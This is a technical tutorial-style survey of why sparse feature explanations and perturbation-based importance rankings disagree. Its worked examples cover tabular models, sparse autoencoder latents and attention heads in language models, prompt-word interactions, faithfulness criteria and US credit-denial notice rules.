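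Most interactions hide a feature only partly. In the model X1 + X1·X2, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear surrogate is X1 alone, with an R² of 0.5. X2 gets a coefficient of zero, but its permutation score is 2, half of X1's score of 4. The analyst can test for this by adding the product X1·X2 to the surrogate, which raises the R² to 1 and brings both features into the sparse explanation.

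Perturbation methods also differ in how they count interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of score:

- A **pure** effect counts only what a feature does by itself.
- A **partial** effect, such as a Shapley value, adds an equal share of each interaction that involves the feature.
- A **full** effect adds the whole of every such interaction.

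In the exclusive-or model, the entire signal is an interaction between the two coins, with a variance of 0.25. Each coin has a pure effect of 0, a SAGE value of 0.125 and a refit score of 0.25. Adding either coin alone to an empty model would suggest that it doesn't matter, while removing either one from the full model would suggest that it accounts for the entire signal.

### Several sufficient causes

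Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a past default or too much debt, and one applicant has both. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal, so a smallest explanation names only one of them. Removing just one doesn't change the decision, so a one-at-a-time perturbation test would give both features a score of zero.

If the bank instead refuses only applicants who have both a past default and too much debt, the sufficient reason must include both facts, and removing either one reverses the decision. The table compares the two rules for the same applicant. A refusal is 1, an approval is 0, and the baseline applicant has neither problem.

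| Score for each feature | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding it to the baseline (pure) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (partial) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing it from this applicant (full) | 0 | 1 |

Shapley values split the credit equally under both rules, so the applicant can't use them to work out whether fixing one problem would be enough. Removal scores do show this, but under the OR rule they could also make it look as if neither problem mattered.

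The global permutation ranking doesn't distinguish the rules either. If the two problems are independent and each affects half of all applicants, both features have a permutation score of 0.25 under both OR and AND. Clustering features by correlation would not reveal the overlap under OR, because the two problems are uncorrelated.

To test for more than one sufficient reason, the analyst can find one, set its features to the baseline, and check whether the decision stays the same. If it does, the remaining features contain another sufficient reason. Repeating this until the decision changes also works for three or more sufficient reasons, where removing features in pairs would not be enough.

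### Rare features and local explanations

Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in 1% of rows and raises the prediction by 10. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so its permutation score is 2 × 10² × 0.0099 = 1.98. An ordinary feature with a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1 scores 2. Their global scores are almost equal, but in rows that have the rare feature, it raises the prediction by 9.9 relative to its average contribution, while the ordinary feature typically moves the prediction by about 1. A sparse explanation of one of those rows would almost always rank the rare feature first.

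The rare feature's score is also harder to estimate. A test set of 1,000 rows would contain about ten rows with the feature, and chance variation in that number alone would change the score by about 30% from one test set to another.

If the rare feature's effect were 1 instead of 10, its score would be only 0.02. In *LeAP*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) consider such low scores for rare features a bias in permutation importance. They work on recommender systems, where many features have a default value in more than 99% of rows. Shuffling such a feature mostly swaps one default for another, so the loss barely rises. They argue that analysts then wrongly discard features that matter for unusual users or items.

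LeAP trains a gate for each feature that mixes its real values with shuffled ones. A penalty pushes the gate towards the shuffled values, with a strength proportional to how much shuffling changes the feature on average. This average change is 0.02 for the rare feature and 1.13 for a normally distributed feature with variance 1. If both have a coefficient of 1, the normally distributed feature's permutation score is about 100 times the rare feature's, but less than twice as large when each score is divided by the strength of its penalty.

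Huang and colleagues report that LeAP removed over 3,600 of more than 12,000 input dimensions from a commercial search system without harming its main business metrics. Other methods reduced performance before they had removed 600 dimensions. LeAP also adjusts for features that have many dimensions, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from its treatment of rare features.

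The low permutation score correctly measures how much the rare feature adds to average accuracy, but it is a biased measure of how much the feature matters when it is present. To measure that, the analyst can average the rise in loss over only the rows that have the feature. In the example with an effect of 10, this raises the rare feature's score from 1.98 to 99, while the ordinary feature's score on the same rows stays at 2.

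A feature can also matter only in some rows without being rare itself. Suppose a company has 100 customer segments of equal size. The model's prediction is X1 in the first segment, X2 in the second, and so on, and each feature has variance 1. Shuffling X1 adds 2 to the loss in one segment and nothing elsewhere, so its permutation score is 0.02. The segment label scores 1.98. The rest of the ranking is the same as for 100 small effects, but here a list of just the segment and one feature completely explains any single prediction.

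The changes in predictions on individual rows distinguish the two cases. Shuffling a feature changes nearly every prediction slightly when there are many small effects, but when there are segments it changes 1% of predictions a lot and does not change the rest. The analyst can also make the perturbation ranking local by perturbing the features only on rows like the one being explained, instead of combining local explanations into a global ranking.

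### A surrogate that does not fit the model

A surrogate's ranking is informative about the original model only if the surrogate's predictions are close to the model's. Suppose the model is X1² + 0.5·X2, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X1² is uncorrelated with X1, so the best linear surrogate is 0.5·X2 plus a constant. This surrogate ranks X2 first and gives X1 a score of zero, while the permutation scores are 4 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. The surrogate's R² is only 0.11, so its ranking is not worth comparing with the permutation ranking.

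The R² also limits how important the dropped features can be. If the surrogate leaves out some features, its squared error must be at least the variance that those features add to the model's predictions once the kept features are known. Redrawing the dropped features given the kept ones changes the predictions by twice that variance, on average, in squared terms. Therefore,

**average squared change from redrawing the dropped features ≤ 2 × (1 − R²) × variance of the model's predictions**

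If R² is 0.95 and the predictions have variance 1, the dropped features can score at most 0.10, even when scored together. In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.89 × 2.25 = 4, which equals X1's score.

For independent features, shuffling gives the same result as redrawing, so the limit also applies to permutation scores. When features are correlated, a permutation score can exceed the limit. In the earlier copied-feature example, where X1 is a perfect surrogate for (X1 + X2)/2, the limit is zero but X2 scores 0.5. A score above the limit therefore shows that shuffling has created feature combinations unlike those used to measure the fit.

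The analyst should calculate the R² on the same held-out rows as the perturbation scores. LIME calculates its own R² on altered inputs, so that value may overstate or understate how well the surrogate fits the real rows.

### Finding the cause

Several causes can be present at once. The surrogate's fit and the scope of each ranking are worth checking first, because neither check requires retraining the original model. A low R² can come from a curved effect, an interaction or a feature list that is too short, so it does not identify the cause by itself. Adding squared terms tests for a curved effect, adding product terms tests for an interaction, and allowing more features tests whether the list is too short.

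| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The sparse list changes between samples, and many features have similar, low permutation scores | Many small effects, or redundancy | Retrain without all the dropped features. A clear rise in loss points to small effects, and almost no rise points to redundancy. |
| The sparse list changes with the baseline category | Coding | Shuffle the original variable as one unit. |
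| A surrogate with a low R² drops a feature that has a high permutation score | An interaction or a curved effect | Add products and squares, and see whether the R² rises. |
| Removing any one feature leaves a prediction unchanged | Several sufficient causes | Set one sufficient reason to the baseline, and look for another. |
| A feature leads some local explanations but ranks low globally | A rare feature or a local effect | Compute its score only on the rows where it is present or active. |

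## Comparing the rankings inside language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, an activation has 3,584 numbers, and few of them have a clear meaning on their own. Researchers therefore often rewrite activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

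**activation = constant + z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + … + error**

Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its z is how strongly it fires at that position. Almost all the z's are zero. One public autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 latents, and about 32 of them fire at a typical position.

Only a few latents fire on any one prompt, but different latents fire on different prompts, so a researcher who wants to know which ones matter when the model names a country's language still has to choose among hundreds of candidates. Researchers usually record activations on many prompts and keep the latents whose firing best tracks the model's answer. They may score each latent by a correlation, a difference in average firing between two groups of prompts, or its coefficient in a linear probe (a regression that predicts some target from activations). They then test the chosen latents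 by ablation, which replaces a latent's z with zero or another value, or by steering, which adds a multiple of its direction to the activation. The shortlist is a sparse ranking based on observation, and the tests give a perturbation ranking.

### What activations can reveal about an intervention

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of ranking on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one public autoencoder for each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 others to measure effects on the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task. They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across groups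 mostly picks up differences between answers and lengths.

Their main selection method, FDFI, is a version of Du and colleagues' disentangled feature importance, which divides credit among correlated features. FDFI uses only activations and outputs. It selected between 24 and 481 latent-task pairs, depending on the model.

Activations and outputs alone may not determine what an intervention will do. In the earlier example with a feature and its exact copy, the models X1 and X2 fit the data equally well, although shuffling X1 affected only one of them. The same problem arises with activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Running prompts shows how the output varies along the directions in which activations differ from prompt to prompt, but steering can push an activation outside these directions. Guo and colleagues prove that if the average edit points even partly outside them, the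 same data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof allows the model's response to be any function in a broad class, so it would not apply if the researcher had good reason to assume a particular form.

In the evaluation data, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the explored directions. This is not very surprising, because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ in at most ten directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction would lie almost entirely outside those ten.

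A researcher who has the model itself can get the missing information from the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which takes one backward pass through the network for each prompt. The predicted effect of a small edit is then

**gradient prediction = average over prompts of (edit × gradient)**

where the multiplication is number by number, followed by a sum. Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution.

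### Three reasons for the gap

A probe also implies a prediction, which is its coefficient times the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap:

**probe prediction − gradient prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance**

- The **Stein residual** arises when the output curves. Suppose an activation is either 0 or 2, and the output rises from 0 to 1 between those values but is flat close to each. A regression gives a slope of 0.5, while the gradient is zero on every prompt.
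- The **omitted-variable term** arises when the probe's input moves together with something that the edit leaves alone. If two numbers in the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a coefficient of 1, but editing the first has no effect.
- The **edit–gradient covariance** appears when the model is more sensitive, or less, on the prompts where the edit is larger. Suppose a latent fires at strength 2 on half the prompts, where the gradient along its direction is 1, and is silent on the rest, where the gradient is −1. The average gradient is zero, so an average-based prediction is zero, but zeroing the latent lowers the output by 1 on average. This term vanishes for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt.

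For steering along the FDFI-selected directions, the gradient prediction was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each roughly half the size of the coefficient or more. For ablation on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the pairs where the gradient predicted a noticeable one. Almost all of the latents in these pairs never fired at the final token position, the only position the probe read.

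### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues then zeroed latents one at a time and compared the predictions with the actual changes in output.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with real effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
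| Correlation with real effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Guessing the sign at random would be right half the time. The probe did worse because it often predicted zero, which counted as a miss, so its low scores do not mean that it usually predicted the wrong sign. Averaging the probe's input over all prompt positions removed nearly all the zero predictions, but the averaged probes still had the opposite sign to the gradient prediction for 16% to 54% of pairs, depending on the model. The gradient also did better on the correlations, which are a fairer comparison. On the Gemma models, though, the gradient predicted the direction of an effect much better than its size.

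Steering gave similar results over a limited range. The gradient prediction was almost perfect for tiny steps, as expected of a derivative. When the step matched the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient was closer than the probe for at least 98% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times that step, the gradient prediction was off by more than half its own size for at least about two-thirds of these pairs.

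The experiment also measured how well the activation-based order agrees with the steering order. Of the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two FDFI-selected latents, the gradient correctly identified the latent with the largest steering response in 16 when the step equaled the highest activation. The FDFI score did so in three and the probe coefficient in one, while random choice would be right in about three. For smaller steps, the median Spearman correlation between FDFI scores and steering responses was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. Among the latents selected by FDFI, the score therefore barely predicted which one would have the largest effect.

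FDFI was better at choosing a set of latents. The table shows the average effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, of zeroing up to ten latents together on prompts not used to choose the set.

| How the latents were chosen | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient prediction | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
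| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The gradient sets had larger effects than the correlation and coefficient sets in all 28 combinations tested. The gradient sets' lead over FDFI was uncertain because the interval that allows for variation between tasks included zero. FDFI's latents were selected using many more prompts than the other methods used, which may explain part of its advantage over correlation. Guo and colleagues specified this comparison after seeing their main results but before running it.

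Guo and colleagues illustrate a disagreement between the rankings with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that FDFI ranks first among 39 changes the probability to 0.353. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose the example after the fact, with a rule that required the gradient-selected set to have a larger effect than the FDFI set, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

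### A few latents that dominate the ablation ranking

An ablation ranking can also be misleading. In many language models, a few numbers in an activation become enormous at certain token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these massive activations caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. For each model, they trained several autoencoders with different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one raised the language model's loss. They counted a latent as shared if another seed's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

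In GPT-2, the latents that seemed most important were less reproducible than random ones. On average, about three of the top 50 were shared with another seed, compared with about 23 of a random 50.

The likely cause is cancellation between latents. These autoencoders kept at most 64 latents at each position but did not penalise how strongly they fired, so they could rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that point only slightly along it. For example, two latents could rebuild a dominant part of size *a* if each had a cosine of 0.1 with the dominant direction and fired at strength 5*a*, and their remaining parts were opposite and cancelled. Removing both latents would leave a squared error of *a*², but removing only one would leave 25*a*², because the other latent's remaining part would no longer be cancelled. Shuffling one feature in the model X1 − X2 had a similar effect.

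Two measurements support this explanation. In four of the most affected models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction produced 88% to 100% of the average effect of removing the whole latent. In GPT-2, the effects of removing each of the top 50 latents separately added up to 4.8 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss). Removing 455 latents together, a group that should include nearly all of the top 50, raised the loss by only 2.4 nats.

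Delisle and Tan then left out of the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of latents.

| Model | Top 50 shared, all latents | Top 50 shared, after exclusion | Average effect, all latents | Average effect, after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 0.054 | 0.006 |
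| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.018 | 0.015 |

After the exclusions, the average ablation effect of the top 50 latents fell to between a sixth and an eighth of its original size in the first three models. Zeroing an excluded latent did damage the model's predictions. But another autoencoder would rebuild the same direction from different latents, so a large score for an excluded latent reflects the autoencoder's dictionary more than the language model.

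The exclusion also made the ranking somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and tried to use them to change whether the model preferred "is" or "are" after a sentence's subject. The success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, which has less extreme activations, it stayed at about 64%.

Adding a lasso-type penalty on how strongly latents fire had a similar effect on stability. The share of GPT-2's top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The two latents in the example need a total strength of 10*a*, while a single latent along the dominant direction needs only *a*, so the penalty favours the single latent. A limit on the number of latents, like best-subset selection, does not distinguish between small and large coefficients.

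The results of Guo and colleagues are probably less affected, because they left the first token position unchanged in every intervention. Excluding that position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remains at 99.7%, so excluding the first position does not work for every model.

### The replacement value

Ablation rankings also depend on the value that replaces a latent's z. For example, two latents might affect the output equally per unit of strength but fire in different patterns. One, the rare latent, fires at strength 10 on 1% of positions and is otherwise zero. The other, the constant latent, fires everywhere, at strength 9 or 11 with equal probability. The table gives the average squared change in z.

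| Replacement | Rare latent | Constant latent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 101 |
| The latent's average | 0.99 | 1 |
| A random draw from all its values | 1.98 | 2 |
| A random draw from its non-zero values, only where it fires | 0 | 2 |

Replacing a latent's value with zero makes the constant latent look a hundred times as important as the rare one, while replacing it with the average or a random draw from all its values makes the two look nearly equal. Drawing only from non-zero values gives the rare latent no importance, because it always fires at the same strength. Zeroing measures what the model loses when a latent is silent, and averaging measures what it loses when the latent stops varying. Drawing from non-zero values measures only how much the strength of firing matters, not whether the latent fires.

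Delisle and Tan measured how well each type of ranking agreed across seeds. In GPT-2, the sharing rate among the top 50 latents was 5.5% with zeros, 4% with averages, 4% with draws from all values and 83% with draws from non-zero values. These rates don't directly measure the overlap between rankings, but they do limit it. If one list of 50 has three latents that are shared across seeds and another has 41, the lists can have at most 12 latents in common, the first list's three shared latents and the second list's nine unshared ones. A plausible reason for the difference in rates is that massive activations have nearly the same size each time, so a non-zero draw leaves most of the cancellation intact.

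The pattern was weaker in Pythia-1.4B, where draws from non-zero values gave a rate of 27.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, every replacement gave a rate above 90%. A researcher can check whether the choice of replacement value matters by recomputing the ranking with a second value.

### Compensation for a removed component

Removing one component can also change what later components do. Suppose an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) adds 1 to the score of the correct answer. A head in a later layer adds nothing unless the earlier head is removed, in which case it adds 0.8. Removing only the earlier head then lowers the score by 0.2, and removing only the later head changes nothing. Removing both lowers the score by 1, so ablating the heads one at a time would greatly understate the importance of the pair.

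This compensation resembles redundancy between input features, but it happens while a fixed model runs. Refit importance hides redundancy because the model is retrained. A researcher can detect the compensation by removing components in groups, or by removing the earlier head while holding the later one at its original output. In this example, the second method lowers the score by the full 1. It measures the earlier head's direct contribution, not what would happen if that head failed.

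Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *ProxySPEX* that interactions between attention heads matter when choosing which heads to keep. Working on three layers at a time, they zeroed many random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history, and fitted two surrogate models to the results. The lasso gave each head a separate effect, while ProxySPEX also allowed interactions. At three levels of pruning in the early, middle and late layers, the heads that ProxySPEX chose to keep gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by the lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets.

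This does not show that the heads compensated for one another. Interactions grew stronger in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Those heads read the same input in parallel, so one cannot respond to the removal of another. Their interactions more likely reflect overlapping contributions, since compensation could occur only between layers.

Ablating components one at a time can overstate their importance as well as understate it. The cancelling latents in GPT-2 had larger effects when ablated separately than when ablated together.

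### Words in the prompt

The same comparison applies to the words of a prompt. Much like LIME, a lasso-based attribution fits a sparse linear surrogate to the model's outputs on randomly masked prompts.

This can fail on a phrase such as "never fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model scores the sentence 1 with both words present or both masked, and −1 with only one of them masked. As in the exclusive-or examples, a linear surrogate then gives both words a coefficient of zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a different mistake, in which methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails".

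SPEX instead fits a sparse surrogate in which sets of words can have their own coefficients:

**output = sum over sets of words of (coefficient × sign)**

The sign is positive if an even number of the set's words are masked, and negative if the number is odd. In the example, one coefficient of 1 for the set "never, fails" reproduces all four scores. With hundreds of words there are far too many sets to test, so SPEX assumes that only a few matter. It uses an error-correcting code to choose the masks, so it can recover the important sets from the outputs as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

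The method needs about 20,000 model calls for a prompt with 100 features. ProxySPEX produces an equally accurate surrogate with about a tenth as many. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important interactions tend to be nested. In two tasks, when a set of words mattered, over 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one word also mattered.

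Butler and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews, two question-answering datasets, and images with captions. The inputs had between 60 and 512 features, which were words, sentences or parts of an image. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after the lasso had stopped. SPEX needed many more masks to compete with the lasso.

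The researchers also tested the sparse explanations by perturbation. They used each surrogate to choose a set of features to remove, then measured how much the model's real output changed. Removing the sets chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso. SPEX beat the lasso only on film reviews, with about 16,000 masked versions for a 256-word review. Part of the disagreement between a lasso ranking and a removal test therefore comes from interactions that the lasso cannot represent. These results apply to masked text, which may not resemble any ordinary prompt, and the surrogates were fitted and tested with the same kind of masking.

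SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX can fail when the important interactions are not nested. The simplified "never fails" example is hard for ProxySPEX because the pair matters but neither word has an average effect alone, so splitting a tree on either word first would not improve its fit.

### Reasons that a model states

When a language model explains its answer in words, it usually names only a few factors, so its explanation is also sparse. Kang and colleagues note that such explanations are model outputs, with the same limitations as any other. The matching perturbation test edits a factor the explanation omits and checks whether the answer changes.

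Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the combination of the two uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. They did not compare this result with the model's stated reasons.

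To test whether the word "trolley" affects the answer, a researcher could replace it with "cart" throughout the prompt and sample 200 answers to each version. If the error rate fell from 92% to 60%, the difference would be about eight standard errors, far too large to be chance. An explanation that mentioned only the danger to the five people would then have left out a factor that affected the answer. The researcher should also try an edit of similar size elsewhere in the prompt, such as replacing "stretched" with "warmed up", to check that the effect comes from the word "trolley" and not from rewording in general.

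An unchanged answer does not prove that the explanation was complete, because the edited factor may have been one of several sufficient causes.

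## Which kind of importance an explanation should report

An analyst who knows why two rankings differ still has to decide which one to report. They could reasonably report the features the trained model depends on, the features the data make necessary for prediction, or the smallest set of features that suffices. They could also reasonably start by deciding what they want the explanation to show, because different claims call for different measures.

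### What the trained model depends on

When a bank's model refuses a loan, a feature that the model never reads cannot have affected the decision. An explanation of the refusal should assign that feature zero importance, however well it predicts default. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by changing a feature and looking at the new output. An analyst who wants to check which features the data make necessary for predicting default has to retrain the model or estimate how the features depend on one another.

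*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the marginal and conditional forms of SHAP, which fill in unknown features in the same ways as the two forms of SAGE. It describes the marginal form as true to the model and the conditional form as true to the data. For a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

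They tested the two forms on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, using a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value, so no other order could lower them faster. The test also assumed that applicants could change any feature, including age, without affecting the others. It is therefore good evidence about what changes the model's prediction, but weaker evidence about what would help an applicant.

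Measures of predictive value can fail to show which features a model uses. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained gradient-boosted trees on 20 features and a target that were all independent random noise. Permutation importance on test data rated every feature irrelevant, correctly, because none of them helped prediction. But the trees had overfitted, and marginal SHAP showed which features they were using.

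The main objection to testing a fixed model is that it often means running the model on rows that could never occur. Molnar and colleagues reply that this can be the right choice for measuring how sensitive the model is outside the data. For example, a bank worried about fraud may want to know how its model responds to an application with inconsistent details, because a fraudster might submit one.

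### What the data make necessary

The trained model is usually one of many that predict almost equally well. A biologist doesn't care which of two equally predictive genes a lasso kept. A hospital deciding whether to stop a blood test needs to know how accurate a model could be without that test, and perturbing the current model doesn't measure that.

Chen and colleagues support this position with a second experiment. They took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. At every cutoff in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. Marginal SHAP gives zero to every gene the lasso dropped, while conditional SHAP can still credit a dropped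 gene that is correlated with one the lasso kept.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes. This worked about as well as switching to conditional SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. Both results come from one dataset and a simulated response with no interactions.

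The experiment supports spreading credit among informative features, which is different from measuring whether each feature is necessary. If ten genes are near-copies of one another, conditional SHAP assigns credit to all ten, but refit importance assigns almost none to each. An explanation that is "true to the data" could therefore report either informative or necessary features, and the analyst has to specify which.

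Conditional SHAP can also assign importance to a feature that isn't in the model. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not include body mass index, but conditional SHAP gave it some importance because it was correlated with features that the model did include. This is wrong as an account of how the model computes its predictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could help reveal whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they note other ways to find such proxies.

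### The fewest features that suffice

People can use only a few reasons. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, tells lenders that a notice with more than four reasons for refusing credit is unlikely to help the applicant. Readers given 60 importance scores will probably look at the top few, so they will select some scores even if the explanation reports them all.

Choosing those few features as a set is better than taking the top few from a long ranking. In the earlier three-feature example, the top two features by permutation importance, X1 and X2, are the worst pair for predicting the target.

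To test whether a short list is good enough, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two criteria. ERASER is a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, with seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. The criteria apply equally well to tabular data:

**sufficiency = output for the whole input − output with only the selected features**

**comprehensiveness = output for the whole input − output without the selected features**

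The output is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features alone preserve that probability, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the probability falls without them.

DeYoung and colleagues say that passages marked by people should be sufficient but may not be comprehensive. Several of their datasets had only some of the evidence marked, so they collected fuller annotations for at least some of the test documents.

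The two criteria can lead to opposite choices of explanation. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant with no problems a 0.05 probability of refusal. A past default or high debt adds 0.6, but having both adds no more than having one. A new job adds 0.3. An applicant with all three problems has a refusal probability of 0.95.

| Selected features | Output with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
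|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| New job | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Default, high debt | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Default, new job | 0.95 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The default is a better one-feature explanation than the new job by sufficiency, but a worse one by comprehensiveness. The best two-feature explanation is the default with the new job by sufficiency, and the default with high debt by comprehensiveness.

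The default and the new job together have a perfect sufficiency score. But if the bank refuses anyone with a probability above 0.5, an applicant who fixed both problems would still be refused, because high debt alone keeps the probability at 0.65. A short list can therefore have a perfect sufficiency score and still leave out a feature that would cause a refusal on its own.

This conflict can arise only when features interact, as the default and the debt do here. If each feature contributed a separate amount, both criteria would prefer the list with the largest total contribution, as long as they used the same replacement values. This would be true even if the model converted the total into a probability. When the criteria disagree about lists for a single prediction, the analyst should therefore look for an interaction.

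### Letting the claim decide

The table also shows that a list of features can be read as more than one claim. "Default and new job" is accurate if it means that these two problems are enough for a refusal, but misleading if it means that the refusal depends on them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that this ambiguity explains much of the disagreement about how to test explanations. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour on a particular input, and argues that this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims.

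They break each test of faithfulness into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing tests in this way, including these four:

| Test | Altered inputs | Result that counts in favour | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large fall in the output | One comparison |
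| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Little or no fall | One comparison |
| Explanation infidelity | Random changes to the input | The scores predict the size of the change | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Groups with higher total scores cause larger changes | Correlation |

On this view, the purpose of an explanation should settle as many of these choices as possible. Shanklin and colleagues look for reasons for the choices in the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it, and the interests it serves. This position can accommodate the other three, since an explanation could be used to claim that the model depends on these features, that prediction needs them, or that they are enough.

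An analyst could run several tests and then choose the claim that the preferred ranking satisfies. The best protection against this comes from Molnar and colleagues, who recommend stating the goal of the interpretation in detail before starting the analysis. The framework is also limited to tests that run a fixed model on different inputs, so it cannot be used to evaluate a claim about refit importance, which requires retraining the model.

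### US credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The requirement dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets out the details. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also disclose the key factors that lowered it. Shanklin and colleagues add that the notices are also meant to educate applicants by showing them where they fell short and helping them correct errors.

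Under the rules, a notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This supports reporting what the model depends on. Conditional SHAP alone would be a poor way to choose the reasons, because it can assign importance to a factor that the model never scored. The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so it may need to do more than show that a short list is sufficient.

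Recent changes have not removed these duties. In 2022 the CFPB stated that they apply in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, but in 2025 it withdrew that guidance along with much else. A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule removed the test for policies neutral on paper but discriminatory in effect, but left the notice requirements in place.

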